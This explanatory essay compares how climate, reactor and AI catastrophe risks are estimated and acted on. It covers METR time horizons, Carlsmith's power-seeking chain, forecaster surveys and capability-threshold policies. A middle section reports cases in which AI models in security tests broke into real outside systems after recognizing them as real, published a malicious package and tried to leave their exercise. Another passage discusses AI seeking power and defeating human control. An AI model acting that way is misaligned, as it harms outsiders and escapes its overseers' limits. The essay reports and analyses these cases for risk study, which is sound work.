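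The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues accept. They suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's 10⁻⁹ at face value. Even then, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good answer to doubts about the method, but it doesn't help if the method is right and the 10⁻⁶ is far too high because of a poor guess at P(X|¬A).

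The formula is more reliable where experience can supply that number. The maker of the EPR reactor calculated about 7 × 10⁻⁷ core damage accidents per reactor-year, while Raju's count for the world's existing reactors gave 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. If there is a 10% chance that the maker's calculation is badly wrong and the new reactor is no safer than the old ones, the combined rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 75 times the maker's figure.

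### Tiny risks, moderate risks and near-certainties

The same formula lowers probabilities that are close to 100%. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) separates the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have once they allow for the model being wrong. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a model is worthless, in which case either of two candidates is equally likely to win:

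| Candidate's chance according to the model | Chance after allowing for a worthless model |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 999,999,999 in a billion | 99.5% |

The lowest chance rises five-million-fold, while 10% barely changes. The 10% estimate is stable here because the model has only a 1% chance of being worthless, not because higher estimates are more reliable. If that chance were 50%, an estimate of 10% would fall to about 5% if we would otherwise have put the probability at 0.1%, or rise to 25% if we would otherwise have said 40%. The same applies to Ord's later estimate of one in six for an existential catastrophe this century. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would make no real difference to it, but nobody would claim to be that sure of an estimate that involves guesswork.

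### Errors in measured trends

Measured trends can also have flaws that their stated uncertainty leaves out. The 30-year warming trend is about five times its standard error, so the odds against chance alone producing it are millions to one. A fault in the instruments or the data processing is far more likely than that, and such a fault caused the false cooling in the early satellite record.

The best protection is to have several lines of evidence with different weaknesses, as Giddings and Mangano did. Suppose land thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and glaciers each had a 5% chance of wrongly indicating warming. If the errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be about 1 in 160,000. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault common to all four would raise this to about 1 in 1,000. So another analysis of the same thermometer readings adds less than a different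 kind of measurement.

Researchers can also keep checking a trend as new data arrive. But if a collider safety study contains an error, the experiment will almost certainly not reveal it, because a catastrophe is very unlikely even if the study is wrong.

### Models that no outcome will test

Thompson and Smith (2019) draw a related distinction between "weather-like" and "climate-like" tasks in *Escape from model-land*. A weather model that produces a forecast every six hours makes about 7,300 in five years. Meteorologists can compare each one with what happened and learn how far ahead the model is useful and in which conditions it fails. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may come long after the model has gone out of use.

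The names "weather-like" and "climate-like" are a little misleading, because both kinds of question arise outside weather and climate, even about a single technology. How often a reactor's pumps fail is a weather-like question, while how often its core will melt is much closer to a climate-like one. Thompson and Smith's examples of climate-like questions include how Greece leaving the euro would affect the currency, and whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere.

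While developing the atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Kent describes their analysis as convincing, but they gave no probability and noted that the reaction might be more complicated than they had assumed. Yet in a 1959 magazine interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the tests would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When Kent asked him about this in 2000, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up, and called it "far, far too large". The fact that the bombs didn't ignite the atmosphere doesn't show whether three in a million was a reasonable figure.

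Thompson and Smith argue that adding detail to a model can make it less accurate, because in many complex systems a small error in the equations can eventually produce a very large error in the forecasts. In a task like weather forecasting, checking the next few hundred forecasts against what happened would reveal any loss of accuracy. Without such a test, they say, anyone who treats a model's output as a real-world probability is implicitly judging the model to be perfect. In Ord and colleagues' formula, that means setting P(¬A) to zero.

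Thompson and Smith recommend that experts say openly how far they trust the model, citing the IPCC's 2013 report as an example. Climate models gave a range for the temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of their results, but the IPCC judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. That raises the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Even if inadequate models always gave a range that missed the real temperature, the chance that these models were inadequate would have to be about 26% to produce such an increase. This doubt is far larger than the ones that Ord and colleagues considered for colliders, and it concerns models that have matched past warming fairly well. Scientists who had worked on the models made the judgment, and nobody can check it until 2100.

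## AI: measured capabilities and judged probabilities of catastrophe

Researchers test new AI models every few months, so there is a measured trend in what AI can do. There is no such record of catastrophes caused by AI, and estimates of their probability come from judgment. The trend is relevant to only part of the reasoning behind these estimates and does not establish them, although people often quote the two together as though it did.

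### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, so a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task, t. Such a curve has the form

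P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

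A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found that it had doubled about every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours.

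A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 89 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Researchers have no theory comparable to the physics of greenhouse gases that they could use to predict which rate to expect or when the growth should slow.

### How good is the measurement?

The time horizon is far less precise than the temperature record. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower, whereas WMO's margin for the warming in 2025 was about 9% either side. The best models had begun to pass nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where they would start to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added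 longer tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in those times might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 60% cut would delay the date at which models reach a given horizon by less than five months.

More fundamentally, an hour on this scale may not always mean the same thing. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whether the starting point is 10 or 20 degrees. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like this, so test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer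 tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly within the 2-to-30-minute range without the model having improved very much.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that none of the original tasks involve dealing with other agents and that very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. Some of METR's newer tests support part of this criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff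 judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real workplaces are lower as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

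Much of that gap may arise because METR times professionals who are new to each task. Someone who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam finds larger gaps at 80% success, 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. But those figures compare the companies' results with time horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability, and some of the difference could come from that estimate.

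Witkin's conclusion still goes too far. OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Models are getting better at real research work, even if METR's tests overstate how much of it they can do.

These capability results don't measure danger. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, though people worried about one often cite it. A system probably has to be very capable to take over, but it could be that capable and still follow instructions.

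### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence about whether they do. It describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to other organizations' computers during security tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

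The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking passwords and several hundred lines of data. In all four of its runs, it identified the system as real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets before stopping on its own.

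The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally broke its own target and tried eight times to leave the exercise, but the set-up didn't allow it to. It then found somebody else's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise, and broke in.

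Analysts of reactor near misses can at least count how often the early steps of an accident happen, but even that number is hard to get for AI. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, the January case, which staff identified only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Dividing four by either total would not give a useful rate, since the wider search included a great many runs in which a model had no way to reach an outside system. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside firm, so, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, they are not independent failures.

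The cases show more about what models do once a safeguard has failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorized actions, so this can happen without a configuration mistake.

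These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. The models were trying to finish an exercise that people had assigned them, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. To take over, a system would have to seek power that nobody had meant it to have and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The incidents are evidence that models will sometimes harm outsiders in pursuit of a goal, even after recognizing that the target is real, but they provide very little evidence about how a contest between AI systems and the rest of the world would end.

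### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the closest thing to an event tree for an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith divided one route to disaster into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
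|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
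| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the two emergency generators, but Carlsmith had to judge every number, whereas an engineer can look up how often generators fail to start. Small changes to the numbers compound. Raising each by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

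The chain of premises helps show how much a measured trend can contribute to the estimate. Time horizons bear on the first premise, and the money that companies now put into AI bears on the second. If both premises were certain, the total would rise only from 5% to about 10%, which is the product of the other four. Someone who thinks that companies will find it easy to make AI systems safe can fully accept METR's trend and still put the risk near zero.

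Reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. One reason for such differences is the form of the argument. A list of things that must all go wrong tends to produce a low number, because people are reluctant to give any premise a probability of 99%. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%. Soares prefers to list the things that must all go right. If survival required four successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 59%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but choosing between the lists requires a prior view about whether disaster or safety is the default outcome.

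The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon. As in a reactor study, leaving out a route makes the total probability too low.

### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask many people to estimate the final probability. The most careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and the rest were mostly experts on particular dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The organizers paid them for accurate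 forecasts and persuasive arguments.

For distant questions, including extinction, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. If everyone tries to find the truth, the truth should be the best guess about what others will say. But people who share a mistake can also score well.

These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
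|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few people changed their minds over the months of discussion. A later project by the same institute brought together a "concerned" group, which estimated 25%, and a sceptical group, which estimated 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. These are disagreements about how to reason, so more data on AI models would settle only some of them.

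In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and those who did well on the short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction. The check is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' timing of AI progress, but it doesn't show whose estimate of extinction is better.

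Surveys of AI researchers give similar numbers, but respondents put less thought into each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One group gave a median 5% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median 10% chance of the same outcome happening because humans can't control advanced AI. The second question is narrower, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The groups were large and chosen at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. An effect that large makes it hard to treat either number as a measurement of anything stable.

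### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They accept that a probability for a one-off event can make sense in principle, but they argue that nothing supports these estimates.

An insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI also lacks a theory comparable to the physics that astronomers use to estimate the danger from asteroids. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a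 human brain, but this assumption is far less well established than the laws of motion, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

That leaves judgment. People might still trust forecasters with a good record, but a record in one subject may not carry over to another. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections said that aliens would land within a year, few people would start to prepare.

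Errors about rare events also barely affect a forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so when the true chance is one in a million, G's answer is 10,000 times too high. Suppose the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G's 1% minimum then affects only one question in 100, and even there it lowers G's score only slightly. On a standard measure, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's expected lead is about 0.000025 per question. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. To be 95% sure that F came out ahead, an organizer would need each forecaster to answer roughly a hundred million questions.

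The example makes skill at forecasting rare events look harder to measure than it is, because F and G answer different questions and most of the luck comes from which questions each gets. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on questions where the true chance was below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. If the organizer asked only about events that rare, roughly 1,000 would be enough, which is a large but feasible tournament. However, those questions would have to be about events with a record, such as aircraft failures or earthquakes. AI catastrophe has no reference class, and forecasters who are good at judging those other events might not be good at judging AI.

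Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take part in forecasting it. Scoring may add to the bias, because under the logarithmic rule a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster therefore does best to lean towards the upper end of the plausible range.

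They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would increase the risk, and adopt policies that help even if the danger is negligible. They see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because those forecasts can build a track record.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reply is that a government's decisions can imply a probability even when it refuses to state one. If it weighs costs against benefits and declines to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, it is acting as though that chance were below 1 in 5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor have also implied a number. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% chance of doom optimistic, they commented that this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which puts their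 own threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

The reply works best when the effect of a measure is known. A government that doubts a restriction would work, or fears it would backfire, can reject it whatever its view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the issue of legitimacy. They think a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and "an expert felt it was 3%" is not much of a reason. This is a good objection to a costly ban, but a much weaker one to, say, requiring companies to report incidents.

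A second reply is that ignorance doesn't favour low numbers. A reader makes this point in a comment under the essay, and asks how anyone so unsure of the risk can be confident that restrictions would increase it. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%, the middle value is 0.1%, but the expected loss depends on the average, which is 1.7%. So part of the upward lean that Narayanan and Kapoor object to follows from calculating the expected loss correctly. But the average depends almost entirely on whether 5% belongs in the list, which is the point in dispute. The argument-failure formula has the same weakness when nobody can say how likely disaster is if the report is wrong.

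Defenders of the estimates also point out that governments rely on judgment elsewhere. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, American officials put the chance that he was there at anything from about 40% to 95%, and the president still had to decide. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy asked ten experts how likely a volcano was to break through a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and their combined estimate was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Both cases show that judgment can be good enough to act on, but those judgments had more evidence behind them than estimates of extinction from AI do. The officials had months of surveillance, and the experts had the dates and positions of old eruptions nearby.

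### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is asking for a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a die, and one has a star and two are blank, how likely is a star on the next roll?

You have seen three of the six sides, and one has a star, so at least one side in six has a star and up to four could. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the *Belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The higher figure, 4/6, is its *Plausibility*, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. You might answer 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, which lies between the two. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and it closes as you see more sides. These terms come from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch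 of mathematics.

For a catastrophe, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that it will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. The ordinary probability is

p = C ÷ (C + N)

An estimate of 25% can then mean very different things. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 claims to understand the situation fully, as if rolling a die known to have a star on a quarter of its sides. An expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A survey that records "25%" for both omits this difference, which is what a government would most want to know.

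Two groups could agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and still report probabilities 250 times apart, because they disagree about the evidence that things will be fine. If both have C = 0.0005, a group with N = 0.4995 reports 0.1%, and one with N = 0.0015 reports 25%. Lohn doesn't think this describes the real sceptics and worriers, who seem to differ about both kinds of evidence, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they do.

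The method's worst problem is how to combine experts' judgments. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, the combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on which rule the analyst uses. *Dempster's rule* discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up what is left, while *Yager's rule* counts the contradiction as ignorance.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
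|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| The same certainty, from experts judged only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same certainty, from experts judged only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

In the top row, combining two people's weak suspicions gives a stronger one, because the rules treat the two people as independent witnesses. But AI experts mostly read the same papers, so their judgments aren't fully independent. For people judging the same evidence, Lohn recommends a calculation closer to an average, which gives the unreliable pair a Belief of 5.2%.

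The formula for p also gives odd results when ignorance is large, because it leaves ignorance out. The expert who knows almost nothing still reports 25%, based on 0.4% of the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%. Lohn admits that the method can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Experts also have less practice with them than with probabilities. Lohn wants governments to add two questions that don't depend on this mathematics: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

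### Is climate change evidence and AI catastrophe speculation?

People who contrast climate change with AI in this way are right about the central case. Scientists have measured the warming and some of its harm. They understand why it happens, and several of the projections that physicists published decades ago came true. No forecast of an AI catastrophe has yet been tested against events. And no one can calculate the chance of disaster from a 27-hour time horizon the way climate scientists can calculate expected warming from a change in the Earth's energy balance.

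Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay helps explain why the climate evidence is also better suited to decisions. Climate scientists can project warming with and without cuts in emissions, so a government can see what the cuts would achieve. A forecaster's estimate of a 3% chance that AI will cause extinction already includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. The estimate might be low because the danger is small, or because the forecaster expects people to take a large danger seriously. In the second case, if people relaxed because of the estimate, the true risk would be higher than 3%.

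But "speculation" fits some parts of the AI case much better than others. It is a fair word for the step in Carlsmith's chain where humanity permanently loses control. However, hundreds of tests and results from real work show that AI systems are becoming more capable, and these systems have sometimes harmed outsiders while pursuing a task. Companies already use some measured capabilities as triggers for stronger safeguards, which they can do without estimating the chance of extinction.

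The contrast also makes estimates of climate catastrophe look firmer than they are. Estimates of a 2-metre rise in sea level this century, or of when the Atlantic circulation might collapse, have more physics behind them than any estimate of extinction from AI, but they are also judgments about things that nobody has observed. Citing METR's chart as proof that AI will destroy humanity is the same kind of mistake as citing a tide gauge as proof that the Antarctic ice sheet will collapse.

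## Acting on a measured trend

A city with a long tide-gauge record can raise its flood walls in stages and check the gauge before each one, rather than decide today how high the walls should be in 2100. Engineers can delay the next stage if the sea has risen more slowly than they expected, or bring it forward if the sea has risen faster. The city can also set a *trigger* in advance, a measured value at which a planned action begins. People often agree more easily on a trigger than on a forecast. Someone who expects half a metre of sea level rise this century and someone who expects two metres can both accept that work should start once the sea has risen by 20 centimetres.

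### London's flood defences

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it helps protect 1.42 million people from storm tides. In *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, Reeder and Ranger describe how planners in the 2000s prepared for the rest of the century. The planners thought extreme water levels would most likely rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. They also tested their plans against a worst-case rise, which they first set at 4.2 metres and later cut to 2.7.

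The planners started from the defences rather than from the forecasts. For each part of the system, they worked out the water level at which it would no longer be adequate and what could replace it. Improving the existing barrier would cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres. In the original worst case, a rise of 4.2 metres, London would need a barrage, which stays closed permanently and has locks for ships. At about 5 metres, protecting the city in its present form by any means would become difficult. The planners then estimated how long each measure would take and counted back from the level at which it would be needed to a *decision point*, the water level at which somebody has to commit to the measure.

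All the routes began with the same fairly cheap step, raising existing walls, so nobody had to choose between them for decades. When the worst case in the sea level forecast fell from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, the near-term recommendations stayed the same. This is an advantage because the worst case is the part of such a forecast that scientists know least about.

The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, checks the estuary every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. When such figures change, the agency keeps each wall's planned height but moves the date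 by which the wall has to reach it.

The clearest trigger in the plan is a limit of 50 barrier closures a year, on average. The walls upstream of the barrier are lower than those downstream, so the agency shuts the gates when it expects a tide to overtop the upstream walls. Every closure takes time away from maintenance, and above about 50 a year the gates would become less reliable. By 2021 the barrier had closed fewer than 200 times in almost 40 years. Raising the upstream walls would keep closures below the limit for longer by letting higher tides pass.

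The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full review changed:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Finish raising the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

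The agency moved the upstream deadline because of a model's forecast of when closures would reach 50 a year, and it moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's future because it wanted more time for planning and approval. Neither of these earlier deadlines came from a gauge reaching a set value. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the upstream change followed their simulations of future closures, which allowed for faster sea level rise and for cycles of several years in the height of the tides.

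The review also kept all seven options for the barrier open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives similar costs and benefits for four of them: upgrading the barrier, upgrading it and adding areas to store flood water, or building a new one at either of two sites downstream. But until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in a part of England where land is in great demand.

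Even this plan may be too late. Officials have told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by the local news site The Greenwich Wire (2026). A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. If it took 30 years, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030. The German development agency GIZ (2024) cites a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change to the defences. A decision in 2040 would therefore be in time only if the lead time were 20 years and the barrier lasted until 2060. The officials also expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls that would reduce them. The Environment Agency replied that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

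### How early to start

The calculation behind a decision point is short. If a quantity grows steadily, the response has to begin while there is still a margin of

margin = rate of change × time the response takes

Suppose a barrier takes 15 years to build and the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year. Work must start while the water is at least 7.5 centimetres below the level at which the old defences fail. If the rate doubles to 10 millimetres a year, that margin must be 15 centimetres. A barrier that takes 30 years to build needs a margin of 15 centimetres at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one.

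If the rise is speeding up, the margin has to be larger. An acceleration of 0.1 millimetres per year each year, which is within the range that recent WMO reports imply, adds about 1 centimetre over 15 years and 4.5 centimetres over 30 (½ × acceleration × years²). Planners can cover errors of this size by setting the trigger a little lower.

They have much less room for error when a quantity doubles at regular intervals. The response must then begin at

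starting level = danger level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 4.2 times during a response that takes 15 months. To finish in time, the response would have to begin when task length was about one-eighteenth of the dangerous level, when an observer might reasonably think there was plenty of time.

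A delay also matters far more when the measured quantity keeps doubling. If the 15-year barrier takes 18 years, the sea rises by another 1.5 centimetres. If the 15-month response takes 18 months, it has to start when the measurement is 32 times below the danger level instead of 18 times. An error in the doubling time matters as much. With METR's original estimate of seven months, the 15-month response could start at only 4.4 times below the danger level, so anyone who had set a trigger using that estimate would now start much too late.

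The best public models can now complete 27-hour tasks about half the time. If somebody began a 15-month response today and the trend continued, that length would grow to about 485 hours, or 12 working weeks, by the time the response was ready. But nobody has shown that any particular length of task is dangerous, so METR's scale has no known equivalent of the height at which the sea flows over a wall.

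### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have tried to define such levels themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of "if-then" commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

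Under the original policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had proved much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that governments had been slow to act.

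The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What AI systems could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Give significant help to people with basic technical training |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in important roles | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
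| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the first threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. At the fourth, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, among other measures. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry standards alone, but some of its commitments apply if it is confident that its competitors are meeting those standards. It publishes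 reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and remains free to pause.

Other companies' promises have also depended on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability and while developing one with "Critical" capability. It said it might adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

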